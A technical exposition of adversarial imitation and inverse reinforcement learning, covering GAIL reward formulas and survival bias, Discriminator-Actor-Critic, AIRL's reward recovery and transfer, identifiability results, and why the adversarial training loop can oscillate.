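When every episode has the same length, adding 1 to every reward gives every policy the same bonus, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The link between rewards and divergences relies on this. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the link for episodes that have equal length or end with a fixed probability at each step. In many tasks, though, a fall or a success ends the episode, so the policy partly controls how many rewards it receives.

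The usual software gives zero reward after an episode ends. At D = 1/2, where the discriminator assigns equal probability to the expert and the policy, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth about 69 and stopping is worth 0. Under log D, continuing is worth about −69 and stopping is still worth 0. GAIL's formula therefore favours long episodes and log D favours short ones, regardless of what the expert did, an effect known as *survival bias*.

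Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate it with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both trajectories, so its D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so that step has a D of 0. With GAIL's formula and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

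- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 = 1.78
- imitator: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 · 0.69 + 0.97 · 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more than the expert's direct route, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the step back as a mistake.

The discriminator's logit, used as the reward, can be positive or negative, but it can still bias the policy towards short episodes. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The policy can then increase its total reward by ending the episode quickly instead of learning to imitate the expert.

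Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, the one-legged robot, using GAIL's reward formula with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 for every state-action pair. The policy therefore received the same positive reward for every step until it fell. Without using any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved. A good GAIL result on a task like this may therefore be due largely to the formula rather than to what the discriminator learned.

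The same formula failed completely on a task that rewards speed. A simulated robot arm had to learn to reach a block in as few steps as possible, using 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The arm could collect rewards indefinitely by staying near states from the demonstrations without finishing.

Chirra and colleagues found a similar pattern seven years later. AIRL and log D did badly on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games in which a mistake can end the episode, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the policy to end episodes early. On simulated robot tasks with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL.

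### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

The correction that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to let the discriminator judge the end of an episode too. After the last step, the trajectory enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. Both the expert's and the policy's trajectories include it, so the discriminator learns whether having finished is typical of the expert. The final step's return becomes

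r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) / (1 − γ),

where r(absorbing) is learned instead of being fixed at zero. In practice, the method learns this long-run value step by step, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

In the three-state example, every trajectory now lasts forever, so a detour can no longer increase the number of rewards. If the discriminator weights each pair by its discounted frequency, GAIL's formula gives the expert's route a return of 70.0 and the detour 69.0. The expert's return is higher because it reaches the absorbing state earlier, and time spent there now earns a reward.

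Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reduces the number of environment steps the policy needs. GAIL can learn from 200 expert steps, taken from four trajectories, but may need up to 25 million environment steps by the policy, partly because it discards each batch after use. Discriminator-Actor-Critic keeps all past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains both the discriminator and the policy on samples from it. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm, TD3, can learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. Each time the method draws an old step from the buffer, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator.

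A discriminator trained on replayed data compares the expert with a mixture of policies, as it does with the stored samples in Fu and colleagues' version. Weighting each old step by how likely the current policy is to produce it would correct this, but those weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well. On average it needed about a tenth as many interactions as GAIL, and it did better than GAIL on all their standard robot tasks within the first million steps. Their system also differed from GAIL in other ways, including the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the saving is not due to the discriminator's replayed data alone.

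### Searching for a better formula

All the formulas in the table came from mathematical derivations or from experience with GANs. Chirra and colleagues instead searched for one automatically, starting with the formulas of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, plus log D. They gave pairs of formulas and their results to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote new formulas as Python code. The researchers used each new formula to train a policy on the MinAtar version of Space Invaders. They then scored the formula by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. The best formulas went on to the next round.

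After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the discriminator's logit. Since sigmoid(x) is D, this equals D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). The reward stays between 0 and 1 and is 0.44 for action a and 0.04 for action b in the two-action example. Compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20 per cent and raised the normalised score by 12.5 per cent on Space Invaders.

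The formula also worked on tasks outside the search. It clearly beat all four older formulas on two other MinAtar games and had a higher average score on five simulated robots, although AIRL's median there was slightly higher. Its advantage over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularised (kept from fitting its data too closely). Across three MinAtar games, it scored higher than GAIL under three of five settings, including 0.80 against 0.32 with one method and 0.85 against 0.73 with another. GAIL scored higher with no regularisation, 0.85 to 0.80, and with an entropy bonus, 0.73 to 0.61.

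Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the new formula rewards poor behaviour. Most logits during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random actions. At −2, GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.127, while the new one gives 0.002. The new formula barely rewards the worst behaviour but still gives better actions more reward than mediocre ones. A second search on the same game found formulas of similar shape.

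The new formula may also have succeeded on MinAtar because it is always positive, so it rewards survival, and the search took place on a game where staying alive helps. The robot results are better evidence of a general advantage because those episodes had a fixed length. The formula lacks the usual theoretical support because the search did not require it to correspond to an f-divergence.

### Using the probability itself

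Researchers who train language models have taken an interest in the simplest formula, r = D. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the discriminator with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The reward is g(D) for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where g is a function still to be chosen. The expected reward is the proportion of correct answers multiplied by a measure of how closely the correct ones resemble the demonstrations.

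The logit would be a poor choice for g(D) in this product. A correct answer with D = 0.1 would receive a reward of −2.20, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. The logit also has no lower bound, so the discriminator could outweigh the verifier. With g(D) = D, every correct answer receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is more than any wrong answer receives.

This choice also has a divergence behind it. If p and q are the frequencies of a sample in the demonstrations and in the model's output, an optimal discriminator gives

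average of D over the model's samples = Σ pq/(p + q) = 1/2 − 1/4 · Σ (p − q)²/(p + q).

The last sum is the *Vincze–Le Cam divergence*, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A higher average D therefore means a smaller divergence. In the two-action example, the divergence is 0.198 and the average D is 0.45.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use D as the only reward, with no verifier. They chose it because training was more stable in practice, and they point out that the unbounded logit can make policy gradients very noisy. Their algorithm normalizes the rewards for several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four answers have a D of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0001. After normalization, the gap between the second and third answers is 0.49 with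 D as the reward but only 0.10 with the logit, because the fourth answer's extreme logit makes the standard deviation so large.

Like GAIL's formula, D is always positive, so rewarding the policy with it at every step would favour long episodes. Bou and colleagues avoid this because their discriminator scores each finished answer once, however long it is.

The drawback of a bounded reward is that it barely changes when the discriminator is confident. When a sample's D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of only 0.009, its logit rises by 2.31. Bounding a reward is also not enough to make it effective. On Space Invaders, Chirra and colleagues compared their formula with each of its two factors used alone. All three lie between 0 and 1, but the factor sigmoid(x), which is D itself, performed worst.

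## Discriminators that contain a reusable reward function

An unrestricted discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere by the end of training, so a new policy trained from scratch against it would learn nothing. Finn and colleagues point out that GAIL's cost function stays implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered, which is why GAIL keeps the policy and discards the discriminator. Reusing a reward in another environment requires a discriminator with more structure.

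For whole trajectories, the optimal discriminator is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the expert's density and q the policy's. An unrestricted network has to learn this entire expression, so its output must change whenever the policy does. But the probability of a policy's actions can be computed, unlike the probability of an ordinary image generator's images. Finn and colleagues therefore insert the known q into the formula and train the network to represent only p. The discriminator's output still approaches 1/2 as the policy improves, but the learned part continues to represent the expert's density.

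### Guided cost learning

The method for learning p comes from guided cost learning, which models p as exp(R)/Z. It estimates Z by *importance sampling*, averaging exp(R)/q over the policy's trajectories.

The three routes to work, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a Z of 11.1, show how unreliable this can be. Suppose the policy takes the best route 1 per cent of the time and the other two equally often. Each trip by the best route then contributes 7.39/0.01 = 739 to the average, while trips by the others contribute 5.5 and 2.0. The long-run average is 11.1, the correct value of Z. But a batch of 50 trips has a 61 per cent chance of missing the best route, in which case the estimate is near 3.8. If the best route appears once, the estimate is near 18.

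Training the policy reduces this noise by bringing q closer to p. If the two were equal, every trajectory would contribute Z and one sample would be enough. The method also samples from the demonstrations, because they cover the high-reward trajectories that a poor policy misses. It draws from an even mixture μ of demonstrations and policy samples and divides by ½p̃ + ½q, where p̃ is a rough estimate of the demonstrations' density. If the demonstrations follow the model's probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, no trip in the example contributes more than about 22.

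### Building the policy's density into the discriminator

With rewards in place of the costs that Finn and colleagues use (c = −R), their discriminator is

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)],

and its logit is

log D − log(1 − D) = R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

This discriminator is an ordinary classifier with log q subtracted just before the sigmoid and −log Z as its trainable bias. It needs only the action probabilities from the policy, because the environment's transition probabilities appear in both the expert's density and the policy's and cancel.

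If the policy takes the three routes equally often and the learned rewards are correct, D is 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 for all three routes, but R is still 2, 1 and 0. The best R depends only on the expert, and Finn and colleagues suggest that this could make training much more stable.

### The equivalence with maximum-entropy IRL

Training this discriminator and its policy turns out to be the same as running guided cost learning. The proof compares how each procedure sets Z, the reward and the policy. Let

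m(τ) = ½ exp(R(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ),

which is the model's estimate of the density of the mixture μ. Inserting D into the cross-entropy loss gives, apart from a constant,

L = log Z − E_p[R] − E_q[log q] + 2 E_μ[log m].

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(R)/m].

This is guided cost learning's estimate of the partition function, with the current model exp(R)/Z used as the rough density p̃. Fitting the classifier's bias therefore removes the need to calculate Z separately.

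For the reward's parameters, the gradient is

−∇L = E_p[∇R] − E_μ[w ∇R], with w = exp(R)/(Z · m).

The weights w let samples from the mixture replace trajectories from the maximum-entropy model, which gives the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. To get an exact match, Finn and colleagues hold m fixed when they differentiate the IRL objective, since m acts there only as a sampling weight.

The policy minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own trajectories. Inserting D turns this into

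log Z − E_q[R] + E_q[log q].

Z stays fixed during the policy's update, so the policy maximises its expected reward plus its entropy. Guided cost learning trains its sampler on the same objective.

The two procedures are equivalent in what they optimise, but alternating updates are not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The estimate of Z is also approximate early in training, because m matches the true density of the mixture only once exp(R)/Z is close to the expert's density.

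### From trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues attribute the trajectory-level method's poor results to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories. AIRL applies the same idea to one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

The network f is the learned part, and the current policy supplies π(a|s). Both terms of the logit have the same denominator, which cancels:

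log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The second term, summed over a trajectory and averaged over the policy's behaviour, is the policy's entropy, so the policy is solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement-learning problem with f as the reward.

The background section of the AIRL paper contains a sign error that can mislead anyone implementing the method. There, the policy maximises log(1 − D) − log D, which would train it to look as unlike the expert as possible. Finn and colleagues' generator minimises this expression. The sign is correct in the AIRL algorithm, the derivation in Appendix A.3, and the survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

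The formula also limits which policies AIRL can train. The open-source implementation documented in imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* raises an error if the policy has no function for computing the log-probabilities of given actions.

In the two-action example, the best f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for a and log 0.2 = −1.61 for b. In the first round the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, and subtracting log 0.5 yields the same rewards as before, +0.47 and −0.92. Once the policy chooses a with probability 0.8, both rewards are zero, but f has not changed. A new policy trained on f with an entropy bonus would again choose a with probability 0.8.

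With more than one state, f also has to absorb the part of the optimal logit that compares how often the expert and the policy visit the state:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[d_E(s)/d_π(s)],

and the last term disappears only when the policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Until then f depends on the policy, so the independence that holds for whole trajectories does not fully carry over to single steps. Fu and colleagues' proof has a matching condition: the discriminator's gradient equals that of maximum-entropy IRL when the policy is already optimal for the current f.

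### What the learned function means

At the end of training, f is log π_E(a|s). To see what kind of reward this is, take an expert who maximises reward plus entropy. Its *soft* action value Q and state value V satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions,

and it chooses actions with probability π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Therefore

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

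This difference is the *advantage* of an action, or how good it is compared with the other actions available in the same state. It is a valid reward, since maximising it reproduces the expert's policy. But it already includes the long-term consequences of each action in the training environment. For example, a driver's advantage for turning left at a junction is high because the left road leads to work, and the learned reward for that turn stays high even if the city closes the road.

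### Reward shaping

The advantage is an example of a shaped reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same under the transformation

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

for any *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long trajectory the additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential except Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so all trajectories from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount. With Φ = V, shaping turns the true reward into the advantage.

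Shaping can be useful, because it rewards progress early and so speeds up learning. The trouble starts when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B, so the best policy always chooses a. With potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B, shaping moves these rewards one step earlier:

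| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | 1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | 1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

Training on either reward produces the same policy. If the two roads are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, b is the better choice under the true reward. The shaped reward still gives 1 for a, so a policy trained on it visits B on every trip and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

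If the shaped reward had depended on the next state instead of the action, it could have accounted for A's new location. But a reward that depends on the next state can also fail under some change of dynamics. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* for a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. By their Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled for every possible dynamics can depend only on the current state.

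### Separating the reward from the potential

AIRL's full discriminator uses this result by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward to be reused. The other network, h, acts as a potential and can absorb the shaping. The optimal f depends on the action, so a state-only reward could not classify the samples correctly by itself. Adding h lets the action affect f through the next state. After training, the user discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

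With deterministic dynamics and a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the optimal f is

f*(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

One solution is obvious: g = r and h = V. To find out whether there are others, write δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) for the error in h. Setting the two expressions for f equal gives

γδ(s′) = r(s) − g(s) + δ(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so δ must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and extend this through chains: if the first state shares a link with the second and the second with the third, then so do the first and the third. In a *decomposable* environment, these chains connect all states. The error δ is then a constant, and g equals r plus a constant. Their Theorem C.1 states this as

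g*(s) = r(s) + constant and h*(s) = V(s) + constant.

The more general claim in Theorem 5.1 is that, in a decomposable environment, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy equals the true state-only reward plus a constant. Such a reward would therefore be disentangled for all dynamics.

The three-state example fails the decomposability condition and shows why it is needed. A and B are linked because both can follow S, but no state leads to both S and A. The true state-only rewards are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B. Rewards of 1, 0 and −2 fit the expert's behaviour equally well, because every visit to S comes with a visit to A or B, and the round trips still earn 1 and −1. In a new environment where the agent may wait in S, waiting earns nothing under the true rewards but 1 per step under the alternative, which is twice the average reward per step of the trip to A.

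If the agent had been free to wait in S during the demonstrations, the expert's choice to keep moving would have ruled out the second reward. When the agent can get from any state to any other, letting it stay put in every state makes the environment decomposable. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet the condition.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems small enough to check the reward directly. Each had 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. After they replaced the transition matrix, new policies computed from the state-only reward were optimal, while those computed from the state-action reward were only slightly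 better than choosing actions at random.

The larger tests used two simulated control tasks. In the maze, a point has to reach a goal behind a wall. The opening is on the left in training and on the right in the test, so retracing the expert's path leads into the wall. In the other task, the Ant robot learns to run forwards in training, and the test disables and shrinks two of its front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

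| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | no reward recovered | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | as given | −8.45 | 315.5 |

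In the maze, the state-only reward is almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it reaches only 41 per cent of the true reward's score, but ants trained with every other learned method fail to move forwards at all. The intact ant had run sideways, whereas the ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl on its two hind legs.

GAIL is a weak comparison because its policy could not be retrained in the new environment. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better one. Its policy was retrained with the same algorithm and still failed, which suggests that the form of the reward caused the failure. In the control tasks, g was linear and h was a two-layer network. A linear g has little capacity to overfit, which may partly explain the successful transfer.

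Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when nothing changes between training and test. On the imitation benchmarks with 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a state-action reward scored 1,840 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,643 for GAIL, 1,811 for the expert and −671 for the trajectory-level method. AIRL with a state-only reward scored 892, less than half the expert's score. The state-only version also did worse than the state-action version on Ant, scoring 1,089 compared with 1,239, but almost as well on Swimmer.

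A likely reason is that the true reward includes a penalty on actions, which a function of the state alone cannot represent. Yu and colleagues describe the standard reward for a simulated walker as a combination of survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. The same limitation may have affected the results for the disabled ant.

### How much a policy reveals about its reward

The experiments cover a handful of tasks, so the general question of when demonstrations determine a reward needs a mathematical answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. Their expert maximises reward plus entropy, as in AIRL, and they assume perfect knowledge of its policy and of the environment. With an entropy weight of 1, choose any function v(s) and set

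r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The expert's policy is optimal for this reward, and v is its value function. Every choice of v works, so observing the policy gives no direct information about the value function.

With 16 states and four actions, a reward function has 64 values. The expert's policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state add up to one. The other 16 are the values of v, one for each state, which can be chosen freely. Setting v = 0 gives log π_E, which is AIRL's f without the split into g and h. Under this reward, every state has the same value, so an agent has no reason to look ahead. It copies the expert because each step's reward already contains the expert's foresight.

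*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It proves that, under fixed dynamics, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in states the expert never visits. An entropy-maximising expert has some chance of taking any action, so in theory it misses only unreachable states. Fifty recordings also leave out many reachable states, and a changed environment may send the new policy into them.

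Some ambiguity in the learned reward is harmless for imitation but not for transfer. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a learned reward can generalise to new dynamics only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. AIRL meets this condition by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the 16-state example, this assumption leaves 16 unknown values, which 48 observed numbers may well determine.

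There may also be no state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour, for instance if the expert saves fuel. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using a least-squares fit to find the value function that makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that f-IRL, like AIRL, assumes a state-only reward.

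Richer demonstrations can replace the assumption. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors determine even a state-action reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not enough if shaping the true reward with one non-trivial potential in the first and another in the second gives the same false reward. That false reward fits both policies. Environments that are nearly alike cause a milder problem, since small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

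All of this depends on the expert's randomness. A driver who takes one route 67 per cent of the time and another 24 per cent reveals how much better the first is, while always taking the first would reveal only that it is the best. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the results carry over to experts with other smooth penalties in place of entropy, but not to experts who always choose the best action, or who do so except for occasional random choices.

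### When outcomes are random

AIRL's recovery theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, but Theorem 5.1 does not. Its proof shows that the learned state-only reward r′ must satisfy

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every action, with some potential Φ. Since the two rewards don't depend on the action, the *average* potential of the next state must be the same for all actions. Fu and colleagues go on to conclude that all possible next states have the same potential. With deterministic dynamics this is correct, because each action has only one next state. With random outcomes it does not follow. Suppose one action leads to X or Z with equal probability and another always leads to Y. Potentials of 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z give both actions an average of 0.

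Cao and colleagues criticise the original decomposability condition for leaving the role of actions unclear. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All its states are linked, so it is decomposable, but the expert never has a choice, so its behaviour is compatible with every reward.

Their replacement condition is that no non-constant function of the state has the same expected next value under every action. If some state-only reward explains the policy, the demonstrations determine that reward up to a constant if and only if this condition holds. In a deterministic environment, the condition is equivalent to decomposability. With random outcomes, decomposability is enough if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Actions are independent if no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.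 The example with X, Y and Z doesn't meet this requirement because it has three next states but only two actions.

The exact condition can hold even with fewer actions than next states. In Fu and colleagues' random problems, it gives 48 equations in 16 unknown potentials, and with random transition matrices, the only solution would almost always be a constant one. This fits their finding that the state-only version recovered the true reward on those problems.

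### Why transfer sometimes fails

Later researchers have not always reproduced AIRL's successful transfers. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three studies from 2020 and 2022 with poor results in some settings. They argue that the fault lies in the reinforcement-learning algorithm and not in AIRL itself. Their case rests on a new condition for transfer,

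rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. They claim that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the discount factor is close to 1, and that large environments almost always meet it.

The claim that this condition is sufficient conflicts with a counterexample from Cao and colleagues. It has two states and a single action, and a coin toss decides the next state. Every entry of P is 0.5, so P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires. But the agent has no choices, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

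The proof assumes what it needs to show, that the difference b between the learned reward and the true one is constant. With a discount factor near 1, b = (P − I)Φ. Zhang and colleagues solve this equation with b set to zero, which forces Φ to be constant. In the coin-toss example, potentials of 1 and 0 give b values of −0.5 and 0.5, so b is not constant. Averaging over the expert's actions to obtain P also discards the differences between actions, which Cao and colleagues' condition uses.

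The argument about large environments has a separate weakness. It assumes that each state's transition probabilities are drawn at random, so every state can lead to every other. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, one singular value of P − I was zero and the rest were near 1, as the theory predicted. In a maze, though, a single step reaches only neighbouring positions, so almost all transition probabilities are zero. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles, but their proof covers only a limited number of affected states, and the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers widened.

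Zhang and colleagues propose learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses fresh samples from the current policy, and then training on that reward in the new environment with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old samples and so needs fewer new ones. They argue that reused samples add variance while AIRL is learning the reward, when the policy needs to stay close to the distribution that the reward implies. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recommends this combination.

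Zhang and colleagues tested it on five transfers, including the shifted maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long, and report significantly better results. Such an improvement would show that the choice of algorithm affects transfer, but not that the demonstrations determined the reward, since a reward can work in five new environments and still fail in a sixth.

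## Why the two updates can oscillate

### A reward that changes with the policy

In the adversarial loop, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action depends on how often the policy takes it. In the two-action example, the reward for a shrinks as the policy chooses a more often, and turns negative once the policy chooses it more often than the expert does. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) call such a reward a local correction signal and attribute much of the instability of adversarial imitation to it.

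Most reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward from each state or action. The critic learns from past rewards, so its estimates become outdated when the discriminator changes. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and its reward rises from −1 to 0. With γ = 0.99, its true value rises from −100 to 0. If each update moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted next value, the error shrinks by 0.1 per cent per update. After 693 updates the estimate is still about −50, and the discriminator may have changed many times by then.

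The harm from a stale critic depends on how the algorithm uses it. If the algorithm only subtracts the critic's estimate from measured returns to reduce noise, a stale estimate makes the update noisier but leaves its average direction unchanged. If the algorithm uses the estimate in place of future rewards, as the one behind Discriminator-Actor-Critic does, a stale estimate can move the policy in the wrong direction. For example, a driver who used to follow too closely would keep falling back after reaching the expert's distance, because the critic still gives that distance a low value. Recomputing stored rewards with the latest discriminator gives the critic up-to-date training data, but the critic still needs time to learn from it.

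### How large a step the example tolerates

The two-action example shows when the loop settles and when it doesn't. With an optimal discriminator the reward is log(p/π), where p is the expert's probability for an action and π the policy's. The policy update π_new ∝ π · exp(η · reward) then becomes

π_new ∝ π^(1−η) · p^η.

Let g be the policy's log-odds of choosing a over b, minus the expert's. The update gives

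g_new = (1 − η) · g.

The gap shrinks only if 1 − η lies between −1 and 1, so the loop converges for 0 < η < 2. Above η = 1, this factor is negative and the policy overshoots the expert in every round. At η = 2, the policy alternates between 0.5 and 0.941 indefinitely, and above η = 2 the swings grow.

If the discriminator is one round late, the reward reflects the previous policy:

g_new = g − η · g_previous.

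Substituting g = xᵗ gives x² − x + η = 0. For η up to 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the gap closes without overshooting. Above 1/4, the roots are complex with magnitude √η, so the policy swings around the expert, and the swings die out only if η < 1. A delay of two rounds lowers this limit on η to about 0.62.

The table gives the policy's probability of choosing a, which should reach 0.8:

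| Policy step | Discriminator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | current | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| η = 1.5 | current | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.739 | 0.826 | 0.786 |
| η = 2.5 | current | 0.500 | 0.970 | 0.150 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| η = 0.5 | one round late | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| η = 1 | one round late | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.800 |
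| greedy | current | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With η = 0.5 and a late discriminator, the policy matches the expert exactly in round 2 and then moves away, because the reward still favours a. It returns to 0.8 in round 6 and falls slightly below it in round 7. With η = 1 it repeats the same cycle every six rounds.

The greedy policy always takes the action with the higher reward. Once it chooses only a, the neglected action b has the higher reward, so the policy switches to b, and then back again. If the discriminator were trained on samples from all past rounds, the greedy policy would choose a whenever a's share of those samples was below the expert's 0.8. The average over all rounds would then approach the expert's behaviour, although each policy would still choose only one action. Stored samples can steady the reward, but they also make it slower to respond to the current policy.

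The limit also depends on the reward formula. Near the expert's policy, GAIL's −log(1 − D) rises half as fast as the logit, and D used directly as the reward rises a quarter as fast, so the limit on η increases to 4 and 8 respectively. A learning rate that works with one formula may therefore be too high for another.

The example leaves out sampling noise, discriminator error and, because it has only one state, the delayed consequences of actions. It also leaves out how a neural network policy generalises, where changing an action's probability in one state also changes behaviour in other states. Any of these can make training unstable at step sizes that are stable in the example, so its limits are no guide to choosing a learning rate.

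### What the convergence proofs cover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a convergence result for a simplified version of GAIL. Its reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights θ. Written with rewards instead of costs, the policy maximises and the reward model minimises

E_π[r] − E_E[r] + λH(π) + (μ/2)|θ|²,

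where E_π[r] and E_E[r] are the average rewards of the policy and the expert, H is a regulariser such as the policy's entropy, and λ and μ are positive weights.

The penalty on θ matters because alternating gradient steps can circle the solution without reaching it. In the simplest such game, one player adjusts x to increase the product θx, and the other adjusts θ to decrease it. Even with infinitely small steps, the pair (x, θ) circles the solution (0, 0) forever, and with finite simultaneous steps it spirals outwards. A penalty on θ damps the motion, so with small enough steps the pair spirals inwards.

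The proof also assumes that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially fast under every policy, that gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance, and that small changes in the policy's parameters have small effects. The policy's learning rate must be small compared with the reward's. Under these conditions, the number of rounds needed to bring the squared gradients below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the batch size needed in each round grows roughly as 1/ε.

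The guarantee covers only the best round so far, which may not be the last, and ensures only a *stationary point*, where the gradients are zero. For example, a policy that almost always chooses b has a gradient close to zero because it rarely tries a, even though the expert prefers a.

Chen and colleagues' convergence proof covers only plain policy gradients, but their experiments update the policy with PPO, which limits how much the policy can gain from a single update. On three control tasks with 500 demonstrations each, one reward update per round worked about as well as ten. A neural-network reward scored slightly higher than the fixed-feature reward, but its training tended to be unstable and took longer. The proof doesn't cover neural-network rewards, although they are the usual choice in practice.

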